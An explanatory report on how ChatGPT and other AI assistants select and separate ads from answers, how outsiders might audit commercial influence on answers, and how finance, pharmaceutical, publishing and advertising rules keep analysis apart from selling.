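A language model that OpenAI has specially trained then reads the chat and proposes candidate ads. If the user writes, "Actually I'll keep the old one, how do I clean the filter?", embeddings will still score vacuum cleaner ads highly because the topic hasn't changed. A model that can follow several turns may detect that the user no longer plans to buy. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes this model as an orchestrator that interprets intent over several turns.

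The system then checks each candidate ad for eligibility, relevance and engagement, applies OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting, and removes duplicates and ads whose budgets have run out. An auction determines which of the remaining ads appears and at what price.

OpenAI calls its ad auction a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a plain second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays just enough to beat the runner-up. The Keyword, a marketing site, gives an example in which a $5 bid beats a $3.20 bid and the winner pays a little over $3.20. Advertisers can therefore bid what a click is worth to them, because their own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay.

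The weighting changes which advertiser wins. OpenAI's help page doesn't include the formula, so the example below uses the standard one, which multiplies each bid by a relevance score. The bids are invented, but they fall in the $3 to $5 range OpenAI recommends for a starting maximum bid per click.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a general electronics shop | $5.00 | 0.4 | 2.00 |
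| B, a maker of small cordless vacuums | $3.50 | 0.8 | 2.80 |
| C, a maker of compact cleaning tools | $3.00 | 0.7 | 2.10 |

B wins, although A offered more. B pays only if the user clicks, and then pays the lowest price that would still have beaten C, about $2.63 (2.10 ÷ 0.8). A would have had to bid more than $7 to win. So bids affect which ad appears, but offering a dollar or two more isn't enough to beat a better match. In February, OpenAI said it would show the most relevant ad first and did not mention bids.

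A last check can still drop an ad that is unsuitable or arrives too late. Otherwise the ad appears below the answer with the advertiser's name, a headline, a description and a picture. OpenAI has since begun testing boxes with several advertisers, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*.

A separate OpenAI model writes a neutral introduction to each placement, and since October OpenAI has been able to change advertisers' headlines and translate their text to make ads more relevant, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). A user may therefore see an answer from one OpenAI model, an introduction from another and a headline altered by OpenAI on the same screen. In an interview for The AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* (2026), an OpenAI advertising executive said that ads should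 be "very native". Native advertising usually means advertising made to look like the content around it, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of visual separation, though the executive may have meant only that ads should suit a conversation.

### What "ads do not influence answers" could mean

In May, OpenAI's Awan told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", as Axios reported in *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). That could mean that advertisers cannot buy words in an answer, that the model writing the answer does not see the ad, or that advertising revenue does not shape how OpenAI trains the model. The design that OpenAI has described supports these three claims to very different degrees.

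OpenAI's description of its ad auction gives good support to the claim that advertisers cannot buy words in an answer. The auction sells a place in a box below the answer, and nothing in the process lets a bidder change the answer itself. Although this is OpenAI's own account, it is specific, and a secret trade in wording would be hard to keep quiet among tens of thousands of advertisers. The claim does not extend to Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September and described in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation that the business pays for, with an agent that is closer to a shop's own assistant than to ChatGPT.

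The design also supports the claim that the answering model doesn't see the ad, at least while it writes the answer above it. The ad services, models and code are separate from the ones that generate replies, and Top Growth Marketing states that the model does not know when ads appear. However, the benefit EconoTimes reports for this separation is reliability, since the answer still arrives if the ad system fails or runs late. That kind of separation doesn't rule out the two systems sharing information.

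Follow-up questions are a harder case. If a user sees an ad for a vacuum cleaner and asks, "Is that one any good?", ChatGPT can help only if it knows what the ad showed or asks the user to explain. Knowing about the ad at that point could serve the user well, but it would mean that the model sometimes sees ads. A statement that the code is separate doesn't settle whether it does.

The ad system's design doesn't determine whether revenue shapes training. Suppose OpenAI compares two versions of ChatGPT. When people complain about weak suction, one version tells them to wash the filter, and the other goes straight to comparing new vacuum cleaners. Both answers are honest. People who use the second version talk more about products, so they see more ads. If OpenAI releases that version partly because it earns more, advertising has changed the answers, even though no advertiser paid for the change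 and the model never saw an ad.

The Model Spec's rule against pursuing revenue for OpenAI would not cover the filter example, because the model there has no such goal. The commercial motive came from people at OpenAI, and it shaped the model through their choice between two versions. The relevant promise is in the February announcement, which says that answers are optimised for what is most helpful, but this is a promise about the company's conduct, not a feature anyone can inspect.

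In March OpenAI reported that its ad pilot had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. This is some evidence that the ads don't annoy people, but poor evidence that they don't influence the answers, because people can't lose trust over a slant they haven't noticed.

### How other companies arrange it

Google and Microsoft run ads in their AI products from advertisers' existing campaigns, according to *LLM Ads Explained*. Google can place ads above, below and within AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. An ad within a summary needs a clearer label than one below it, because readers see it before they finish the answer. Google matches these ads to both the user's query and the content of the summary. Payment need not change the summary, but the summary helps determine who can advertise. If it recommends cordless vacuum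 cleaners for small flats, for example, their makers benefit.

Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answer, and in 2024 it added a generated sentence, which it calls "ad voice", to explain how the ad relates to the conversation. This resembles the introduction that OpenAI's separate model writes. Also in 2024, Amazon told advertisers that its shopping assistant, Rufus, might use a customer's conversation to write text for sponsored products. Amazon can earn money from both the ad and the sale.

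An assistant can serve advertisers without showing ads beside its answers. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, with exceptions for subjects such as health, religion and politics. Someone who asks Meta AI about vacuum cleaners could get an impartial answer and then see ads for them on Instagram.

Each date in the table is that of the latest company statement or outside account supporting its row. Some are more than a year old, and companies in this market have changed course within months.

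| Assistant | Where paid messages appear | What separates them from the answer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, on the Free and Go tiers | A label, a box and a separate ad system | October 2026 |
| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | Above, below and within AI Overviews; also in AI Mode | A label; the ad can sit inside the generated summary | August 2026 |
| Google Gemini app | Nowhere; Google had "no current plans" for ads | No ads to separate | January 2026 |
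| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | A label, with a generated sentence linking ad and conversation | August 2026; design from 2024 |
| Amazon Rufus | Among product suggestions | A label; Rufus may write text to go with the ad | 2024 |
| Meta AI | On Facebook and Instagram, chosen partly from chats | The ads are on other pages | December 2025 |
| Grok (xAI, now SpaceXSI) | In or beside answers, under a plan Elon Musk announced | No published design for the plan | August 2025 |
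| Perplexity | Nowhere; it has dropped ads | No ads to separate | August 2026 |
| Claude | Nowhere | A company commitment | February 2026 |

In 2024, before it gave up advertising, the AI search company Perplexity let brands sponsor suggested follow-up questions, which Perplexity's own model then answered. Advertisers couldn't buy words in the answer, but paying for the question gave them a subtler way to steer the conversation. For example, a company that makes quiet vacuum cleaners would have reason to sponsor "Which vacuum cleaners are quietest?" because the answer would probably favor its product.

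*Claude is a space to think*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, commits the company to keeping Claude free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations and product placements in answers that users didn't ask for. Anthropic argued that even clearly separated ads would give it a reason to maximise the time people spend with Claude. It gave the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant with no advertisers can simply look for the cause, while one that depends on ads has an extra reason to treat the conversation as a chance to sell something.

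This argument is about training incentives, which OpenAI's architecture does not change. Anthropic's commitment removes one such incentive but not all of them, since a company that relies on subscriptions also wants people to keep coming back. Anthropic can also change this policy, though it said it would explain its reasons if it did. The commitment covers Anthropic's own products, so shops that build assistants on Claude may still tell it to recommend the £300 vacuum cleaner.

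### What outsiders can see

Advertisers pay OpenAI and have data of their own, but they see very little that would help them check on it. According to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, ChatGPT matches ads to queries that OpenAI's system writes, advertisers can't see those queries, and OpenAI has no plans to report results for individual prompts. The privacy promise is a good reason for this, but it also prevents advertisers from looking at the answers their ads appeared under. A brand that ChatGPT favoured unfairly would also have little reason to complain.

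OpenAI is developing pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, two companies that check where ads run, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT as Platform Reaches 1.2 Billion* (2026). Their task is to assess "brand suitability", which means whether a conversation is a fitting place for an advertiser's name. This protects advertisers, but users would need someone to check whether advertisers influence the conversation.

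Anyone with technical skill can inspect what ChatGPT sends to a web browser. AI Beat (2026) describes a technical analysis that did this and found that ads arrive in the same stream as the answer's text, as structured data objects that are each marked as an ad unit. A program can therefore count ads exactly, without guessing from the look of the page. Sharing a stream doesn't mean that the answering model saw the ad, and outsiders can't check this from the browser, which receives only the output and not what OpenAI's servers fed into the model.

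Some outsiders have looked for changes in the answers. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* reports that the brands ChatGPT mentioned and the pages it cited began to shift on 1 December 2025, before the announcement on 16 January. Seer is a marketing agency that tracks how often AI systems mention its clients. The timing is weak evidence for the link the report's title implies, because AI companies constantly update their models and search tools. The first ads ran in February, so they cannot explain why a brand gained or lost mentions in December. To tie a shift to advertising, Seer would need to show that later advertisers gained mentions and similar brands that never advertised did not.

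The most systematic outside study so far is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (Lurie and colleagues, August 2026), which audited ad delivery using 91 simulated accounts, run by researchers in place of real users. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, presents the work as an analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers.

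Researchers know everything a simulated account has told ChatGPT, so they can trace a difference in ads to a short list of causes. This is harder with real users, who differ in many ways. Simulated accounts can also test some of OpenAI's promises directly. An auditor could set up accounts that present themselves as 15-year-olds, or hold conversations about depression, and check whether ads appear. A single ad would show that the safeguard had failed. If no ads appear in 300 such conversations, the auditor can be 95% confident, by a standard rule of thumb, that the true rate is below about 3 in 300, or 1%.

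Studying who sees ads does not test whether ads influence answers, however. OpenAI could favour sponsors in its answers, or not, regardless of how fairly it distributes ads. Comparing answers with and without ads from the 91 accounts would not be enough either, because ads follow commercial questions, and answers to those questions contain more brand names. The auditor would find that ads and brand names appear together even if the ad system had no influence on the answers.

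### Searching the answers for hidden ads

Another approach is to look for promotion in the text itself. Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (*Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, 2024) had language models insert ads into answers to search queries, then tested whether other software could find them. The general-purpose language models they tested did poorly. Smaller models trained on examples did much better, with precision (the share of flagged answers that contained an ad) and recall (the share of ads found) above 0.9.

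These results would not apply directly to a live service, because a detector's precision depends on how common ads are. Suppose that 1 in 100 answers contains a hidden ad, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of clean answers. Among 10,000 answers, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 15% of the flagged answers would contain an ad.

A detector also has only the text of the answer to work from. "The £300 model is light, quiet and easy to store" reads the same whether or not anyone paid for it, so the software can detect enthusiasm but not payment. It would do even worse on Qiu and Mei's treadmill case, where the paid advice names no brand. Detectors are probably best at catching clumsy insertions, which a company that had decided to slant its answers would have the skill to avoid.

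### How large a direct test would be

A stronger method, which Qiu and Mei propose, is to change the advertising and see whether the answers change too. Outsiders can come close to making this comparison.

An auditor could test whether ads change ChatGPT's answers by using the setting that lets Free users give up ads for a smaller message allowance. The auditor would open many Free accounts, turn ads off in a random half of them, ask them all the same shopping questions and compare the answers. This is fairer than comparing free and paid accounts, whose users may get different models. Alternatively, a cooperating vacuum cleaner maker could run its campaign only in randomly chosen regions while testers in every region count how often ChatGPT names the maker. Advertisers have been able to set up campaigns themselves since May, as OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced. OpenAI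 is already working with measurement firms on regional experiments like this to learn whether ads cause extra purchases, and the same experiments could show whether ads cause extra mentions.

The difficulty is size. Suppose ChatGPT names the maker in 20% of answers without the campaign, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 22%. The usual formula for the number of answers in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

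where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that if the campaign had no effect, the test would wrongly report one only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For 20% and 22%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,500 answers in each group. For a rise from 20% to 30% it is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290.

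Two people could therefore find a crude slant in a few days by collecting 580 answers. Finding a two-point slant takes 13,000 answers, or about 143 from each account in a 91-account audit. Yet a cautious company would be more likely to produce the smaller slant, which is still large enough to be worth money. If a million people a week asked ChatGPT about vacuum cleaners, a two-point slant would produce 20,000 extra mentions a week.

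The real number would be higher, because answers given to the same account resemble one another. Memory and past chats carry over, so if a user mentions a small flat, later answers keep giving advice for small flats. If the auditor assigns whole accounts to groups, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per account and ρ is the correlation between them. With 143 answers per account and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 2.42. The audit would then need about 15,700 answers in each group, which takes about 220 accounts across both groups.

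A small test can easily miss a real effect. With 290 answers in each group, an auditor would have only about a 9% chance of detecting a two-point rise. An auditor who tests 20 advertisers at the 5% significance level should also expect about one false alarm, even if OpenAI is honest. Auditors can guard against this by naming the brands and questions in advance and retesting any brand that looks suspicious.

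OpenAI could do this far more easily. It could turn the ad system off for a random sample of users, compare millions of answers and publish the result, or let an outside auditor run the comparison. That would be a much better test of whether ads influence a given model's answers than a diagram of separate systems.

Even that experiment would miss any influence on training. Users with and without ads would be talking to the same model, so if OpenAI had chosen that model partly for its revenue, both groups would get equally slanted answers and the comparison would show no difference. An auditor would have to find out which measurements OpenAI rewards in training, and whether the people who approve a release see its effect on ad revenue beforehand.

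## How do banks, drug makers and publishers separate analysis from selling when they use AI?

Banks, drug makers and newspapers had to keep analysis apart from selling long before chatbots existed, and they now have to fit text written by a model into rules and customs made for human authors. Financial regulators can find out how a bank pays the people who write its research, and they forbid some ways of paying them. By contrast, an auditor who suspects that ad revenue has shaped ChatGPT has no right to see what OpenAI rewards in training.

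### Research that served the dealmakers

An investment bank employs analysts, who study companies and publish advice on whether to buy their shares, and bankers, who earn fees when the same companies sell new shares or merge. Companies tend to prefer a bank whose analyst recommends their shares, so a bank can win deals by publishing favorable advice.

Uyeda (2025), a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, recalls in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* that bankers allegedly influenced research for this purpose during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. The best-known evidence was a set of emails that New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, released in April 2002. In them, Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, called an internet company's shares a "piece of junk" while the bank was recommending them to customers.

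The resulting settlement covered twelve investment banks and two individuals, according to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). Ten banks settled in 2003 and two more in 2004. Blodget paid $4 million, Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney paid $15 million, and both accepted lifetime bans from the securities industry.

The first ten banks agreed to pay nearly $1.4 billion. The largest part was $875 million in penalties and repaid profits, which is the figure Roland (2025) gives for the settlement in *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement*. The banks also committed $432.5 million to independent research for their customers and $80 million to investor education.

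The settlement also required the banks to put barriers between analysts and bankers, pay for outside research and print standard disclosures, according to Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). A lawyer or compliance officer often had to chaperone conversations between the two groups. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) lists some contacts the banks wanted to allow, such as a banker listening silently to an analyst's call with a company's managers.

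*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that after the reforms, analysts whose banks had ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares. These analysts were still reluctant to publish negative ratings, though, and recommendations overall became less informative.

*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) compared banks inside the settlement with banks outside it. Bias in favour of a bank's own clients fell substantially at the banks that had settled but persisted at the others, even though the brokerage industry had tightened its written rules for everyone at about the same time. The comparison can't separate the effect of the chaperones from that of a large fine and public disgrace, but it suggests that the written rules achieved little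 by themselves.

On 5 December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining requirements, and a federal court has since approved the change. The banks now follow the same rule as other brokerage firms, Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, which the SEC oversees. The rule, which dates from 2015, bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and bars firms from paying analysts for their contribution to banking deals. Cook points out in *Time to Move On* that the rule also covers more than 250 firms that the settlement never reached. Firms may still use chaperones where they think it appropriate.

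Cook, FINRA's chief executive, was defending his own organisation's rule against Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman who had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the change could corrupt analysts again. Cook's best evidence is a share sale proposed in 2014. FINRA took action against firms whose analysts had improperly helped them compete for the business. Several of those firms were bound by the settlement, so its stricter rules had not prevented the misconduct. The 2017 study supports Levitt, although it examined the industry's earlier rules, not Rule 2241.

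Separating research from banking can also reduce the amount of research. In remarks quoted in Free Writings & Perspectives' *SEC Consents to Modifications to Global Research Settlement* (2025), Uyeda blames the settlement for a fall in research since 2004, especially on small and medium-sized companies. Cook agrees that coverage has shrunk but attributes this to several causes. Uyeda's explanation is plausible because research brings in little money directly and bankers' fees used to pay for much of it.

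### What a broker's chatbot may write

The EU's MiFID II rules let a bank present a document as investment research only if the bank produced it under safeguards such as a barrier between analysts and bankers. Any other investment recommendation is a marketing communication, and the bank must label it as one and state that it was not prepared under the rules that protect the independence of research. Because the label depends on how the bank produced the document, two notes could recommend the same share in the same words and only one could carry the research label.

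This test is fairly easy to apply to AI. If a bank's model can read the deal team's files while it drafts a research note, the barrier between research and deal-making has failed, however neutral the note sounds. The bank would need to give its analysts a separate tool with its own documents and instructions.

American rules for brokers depend more on the audience and the content. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* explains that communications have to be fair and balanced. A registered principal, a licensed supervisor, generally has to approve material for the public in advance, but content that promotes nothing is exempt from this approval. FINRA gives the example of a notice telling members of a workplace pension plan which investment options are closing and what will replace them. If the firm adds a headline or picture that promotes the new options, it has to file the notice with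 FINRA.

FINRA has applied its existing communications rules to chatbots instead of writing new ones. A chatbot's reply to one customer probably counts as correspondence, like a letter. A standard reply that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is probably a retail communication, according to Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*.

As a result, AI-generated answers that no human has seen get a lighter check in advance than scripted ones. A supervisor usually has to approve a scripted answer about retirement funds before a broker uses it with hundreds of customers. If a model writes each customer a new answer, the firm must have procedures for reviewing correspondence, but it doesn't have to read each message before it goes out.

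Stricter rules can apply to personal answers, however. If a broker's AI recommends an investment to a retail customer, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest bars the broker from putting its own interests ahead of the customer's and requires it to disclose its conflicts. A broker would break federal rules if its chatbot recommended a fund because it paid the firm more and hid that from the customer, whereas a shop that gives Reply C, hiding its larger margin on the £300 vacuum cleaner, probably breaks no AI developer's policy.

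Brokers also have to retain chatbot output as a record, according to Plyler's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms also store the prompts, track which version of a model they used and when, and have people check the output for errors and bias. Keeping the prompts is particularly useful because an examiner who saw only a true statement about a fund might miss that the system prompt told the model to favour it.

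The SEC plans to scrutinise fee conflicts and compliance with Regulation Best Interest in its 2027 inspections, according to Almazora (2026) in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*. FINRA wants firms to tighten their controls on AI in the same year, he reports in a later article, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

### When information becomes advice

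UK rules distinguish financial guidance from financial advice. Advice is a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, and a firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to give it. Guidance provides information or narrows the options. Telling a customer that "funds that track an index usually charge less" is guidance, while "you're buying a house in two years, so move your shares into this savings account" is much closer to advice.

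Only about 9% of UK consumers receive traditional regulated advice, according to the FCA's *The Mills Review* (2026), a study of AI in retail finance. The FCA acknowledges in *PS25/22* (2025) that firms have been reluctant to give the rest much help in case they accidentally give regulated advice. Since April 2026 the FCA has allowed a middle category called targeted support, in which an approved firm makes ready-made suggestions to groups of customers with similar characteristics.

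Under targeted support, the firm decides in advance whether a suggestion suits a group of customers. According to CMS's *Targeted support*, the firm must withhold the suggestion if it knows, or ought to know, that it may not suit the individual, for instance because of something the customer has volunteered. That condition is hard for a chatbot to meet because people tell chatbots a lot. If a customer mentions being made redundant during a conversation about pensions, the prepared suggestion may no longer suit them, and the software has to detect this.

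Firms must label these suggestions as targeted support, but the FCA dropped a proposal to make them disclose how they are paid for the service, as PwC points out. Interest was low at first, with only seven firms having applied by 26 March 2026, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Rethinking investor engagement* (2026).

A general-purpose assistant can be far more personal than targeted support because its users can tell it everything about their finances. Yet the FCA says such assistants fall outside its remit, so the main limits are those their developers set. OpenAI's 2025 usage policies, for example, ban tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is involved. The Mills Review warns that paid placement and referral deals could create something very like regulated selling before oversight adapts, and recommends that the FCA examine the problem within three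 to six months.

Many people don't know what protections they have when they use AI for financial information. In a July 2026 FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. In a separate survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% knew they would have no formal route to redress if they followed a general-purpose tool's advice on investments. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports both surveys and adds that in October the FCA asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers, without setting a deadline.

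### Drug makers and the final form

The UK's pharmaceutical trade body, the ABPI, defines promotion very broadly in its code of practice, as any activity by which a company promotes the prescription, purchase or use of its medicines. According to *Social media principles*, published by the ABPI's complaints division, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), naming a medicine next to the condition it treats is likely to count. UK law also forbids companies to advertise prescription-only medicines to the public, so a drug maker could break the rules by posting a factual statement that one of its prescription pills treats migraine.

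Besides sales staff, drug companies employ medical staff such as medical science liaisons, who discuss research with doctors and are not supposed to sell. But what they say can still be promotion, whatever their job title. The PMCPA explains that the UK industry code applies equally to social media posts by employees in medical, commercial, finance and IT departments. Under EU rules for banks, by contrast, whether a document can be labelled research depends on who wrote it and under what conditions.

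In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on how companies may tell doctors about unapproved uses of approved medicines. The agency recommended keeping this information separate from promotion and avoiding persuasive marketing techniques. The FDA therefore already applies something like the means test, at least to communications between drug companies and doctors.

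The approval rule is the most demanding part of the UK code for AI. A company can't issue promotional material until a nominated signatory has certified its final form, after which nobody may change it. According to June 2025 guidance from the PMCPA, AI alone cannot meet this requirement, and a company using AI keeps all its responsibilities under the code. If a complaint involves AI, the panel that hears it may look at how the company governs its use of AI.

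A model can still draft a leaflet, because a person can read and certify it before anyone prints it. Nobody can certify a chatbot's replies in advance if it writes each one on the spot. A company could certify a stock of answers and let the software choose among them. That would be safer, but it would lose most of the flexibility of generated text, and a patient with an unusual question would get a poor match or no answer.

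The code's definition of promotion excludes replies to individual enquiries, provided that they are accurate, stick to the question and aren't promotional. This made sense when medical departments were answering letters, but nearly everything a chatbot writes is a reply to an enquiry, and the company can influence what people ask. For example, a drug maker's chatbot could greet patients with a button marked "What's new for migraine?", in which case the company has written the question as well as the answer.

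### Publishers and the newsroom wall

Newspapers and magazines traditionally keep their journalists apart from the staff who sell advertising. They rely mostly on custom and house rules, and no equivalent of FINRA inspects them. Enforcement often depends on journalists objecting in public.

In 1999 the *Los Angeles Times* devoted an issue of its magazine to a new sports arena, the Staples Center, and split the advertising profits with the arena. The journalists who produced the issue didn't know about the deal. After it came out, more than 300 of the paper's staff signed a protest, and the publisher apologised.

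The journalists couldn't have slanted their articles to please a partner they didn't know about. But managers who did know had power over what the paper covered, and readers couldn't tell whether the managers had used it. OpenAI points out that separate systems write ChatGPT's answers and choose its ads, but a similar separation didn't rule out commercial influence at the paper.

Publishers also label paid articles, but a label doesn't always satisfy readers. In January 2013, *The Atlantic* ran an article paid for by the Church of Scientology and marked it as sponsored content. After complaints, the magazine withdrew it within a day and apologised.

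Publishers' AI policies have concentrated on accuracy and authorship, and few cover selling in any detail. The Associated Press told its journalists in August 2023 to treat anything a generative tool produced as unvetted source material. *Wired*'s policy of March 2023 did keep the traditional separation between editorial and commercial work. It ruled out AI-generated text in stories and editorial newsletters but left open using it in marketing emails, with disclosure.

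The division between reporting and promotion has since become less clear, because the same AI tools now help with both. In February 2025 the news site Semafor reported that the *New York Times* was encouraging newsroom staff to use AI for summaries, search headlines and promotional copy for social media, but forbidding them to have it draft articles. The rule therefore depends on the task. The change is smaller than it may seem, since journalists had long written some of that promotional copy themselves.

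Separating selling from analysis can also exclude the people who would have caught a problem. In November 2023 the website Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of invented authors with AI-generated portraits. The reviews appeared under the magazine's name but had not gone through its newsroom, because they were commercial content. The magazine's publisher blamed an outside supplier, AdVon Commerce, and said the supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles.

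### Which parts does an ordinary company have?

Suppose the vacuum cleaner shop uses one AI tool for everything. A manager asks it which of the two vacuum cleaners suits small flats, and the next day asks it for a poster. The table compares the shop with the three older systems on the features that make a separation between analysis and selling enforceable.

| | US investment research | UK medicines promotion | News publishing | The shop's AI tool |
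|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate staff and pay** | Required | Medical and sales teams, but the code covers both | Customary | No; one manager and one model do both jobs |
| **Sign-off before release** | Licensed supervisor | Nominated signatory certifies the final form | Editor | Whoever typed the request, if anyone |
| **Records** | Required | Certificates kept | Varies | Perhaps a chat history |
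| **Outside inspection** | FINRA and SEC examiners | PMCPA, usually after a complaint | Little | The AI developer's checks for policy violations |

The AI developers' policies include some of these parts, but only for certain uses. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review personalised investment recommendations, which amounts to a sign-off. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires a shop to separate its analysis from its copywriting, or to have an outsider check whether the analysis favours the product with the larger margin.

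The shop could easily add some of the missing parts. An information barrier is easier to set up for software than for people, because a banker can't forget what he has heard. The manager could turn off the tool's memory and start a separate conversation for the analysis, with no mention of margins and no instruction to favour either product. The shop could then save the full conversation, including the system prompt and the AI model's version, and have someone who doesn't earn commission read the result before the copywriting starts.

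The manager could also run the comparison again with the margins included. If the recommendation changes, profit influences the tool's output, and it is worth continuing to keep margin data out of it.

Rules on pay are the hardest to apply to AI. A model has no salary, but companies reward some kinds of output over others, and FINRA warned in its 2026 report that a badly designed reward could lead an AI agent to make decisions that harm investors. The shop can't change how the developer trained the model, but it chooses its own system prompt. If it tries five versions and keeps the one that sells the most £300 vacuum cleaners, it will probably end up with an assistant that favours them, even if nobody wrote an instruction to do so. FINRA forbids brokerage firms to link analysts' pay to banking deals because that link could bias analysts in a similar way.

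## When do advertising codes treat what an AI says as an advertisement?

Brokers, drug makers and newspapers have their own rules for keeping analysis apart from selling. The vacuum cleaner shop has no such rules, but like any business it must follow advertising rules. If a reply from its assistant counts as an advertisement, customers must be able to recognise it as one, it must not mislead them, and someone must be responsible for it. Otherwise the advertising rules don't apply, even if the reply persuades customers to buy.

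### What makes a message an advertisement

In the UK, the CAP Code sets the rules for ads outside television and radio. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), whose members represent advertisers, agencies and media companies, writes and revises it. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an independent body that the industry set up, investigates complaints and publishes rulings.

The Code lists what it covers rather than defining an ad in a sentence. It covers anything in paid-for space, such as posters, online banners and paid search results. It also covers material on a company's own website that is "directly connected with the supply or transfer of goods" or services. It excludes journalism, unpaid search results, live spoken communications such as phone calls, and correspondence with customers about past purchases.

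The website clause covers a lot of purely factual information. In its advice on companies' own sites, CAP mentions rulings that covered a health club's opening hours and a clinic's table of success rates, which reproduced a regulator's data. An older ASA note describes a homeopath who made claims about treating depression and added a footnote that the material was "for information only". The ASA treated the page as an ad because it also listed prices and explained how to order. In another case, the Code did not apply to a company's claims about responsible sourcing because they appeared on its corporate site, among material for investors, with no link to a shop.

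The Code therefore treats even a true and useful comparison as part of an ad when a seller puts it next to a checkout, rather than judging sentence by sentence whether the text informs or persuades.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation, has published an advertising code since 1937, and many national codes draw on it. The current edition (ICC, 2024) defines marketing communications as those that marketers produce primarily to promote products or influence consumer behaviour, which excludes material that mainly informs, entertains or educates. It also extends the rules to AI by counting computer-controlled avatars as influencers and giving AI developers a share of the responsibility where their work affects marketing.

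In the United States, the main rules come from the FTC, which enforces a law against deceptive business practices. Its 2015 policy statement on native advertising treats an ad as deceptive if its format misleads reasonable people about its nature or source, even if every claim about the product is true. The FTC's Endorsement Guides cover messages that people are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser must disclose any connection with the seller, such as a fee or a free product, that the audience wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the endorsement. Since the Guides were revised in 2023, endorsers have included those who only appear to be people, such as invented characters.

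In 2016, the department store Lord & Taylor settled charges that it had broken both sets of principles in promoting one dress. It had paid the magazine *Nylon* for an article that looked like ordinary fashion coverage. It had also given the dress to 50 influencers and paid them to post photos of themselves in it, without requiring them to disclose the payment. The store accepted an order governing its future conduct but paid no fine.

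| | CAP Code (UK) | ICC code (international) | FTC rules (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | Ads in paid-for space; a company's own online material if it is directly connected with selling | Anything a marketer produces mainly to promote products or influence consumers | Any commercial message; endorsements that seem to come from someone else |
| **Duty to be recognisable** | Must be "obviously identifiable"; commercial intent must be clear | Must be easy to identify, and not disguised as news, reviews or private posts | Must not mislead about its source; unexpected connections need a clear disclosure |
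| **Who answers for it** | The advertiser first, then agencies and publishers | The advertiser first, then others according to their role and control | The advertiser; endorsers and agencies can also be liable |
| **What follows a breach** | A published ruling, loss of ad space, vetting of future ads, or referral to Trading Standards | Nothing from the ICC itself; national bodies can have ads changed or withdrawn | An order, with civil penalties for breaking it; penalties for fake reviews without a prior order |

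### What the UK regulator has said about AI

The ASA intends to apply the codes to ads made with AI, ads for AI and ads inside AI products, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. It has written no special rules for them, because it regards the Code as neutral about how an ad is made or where it appears.

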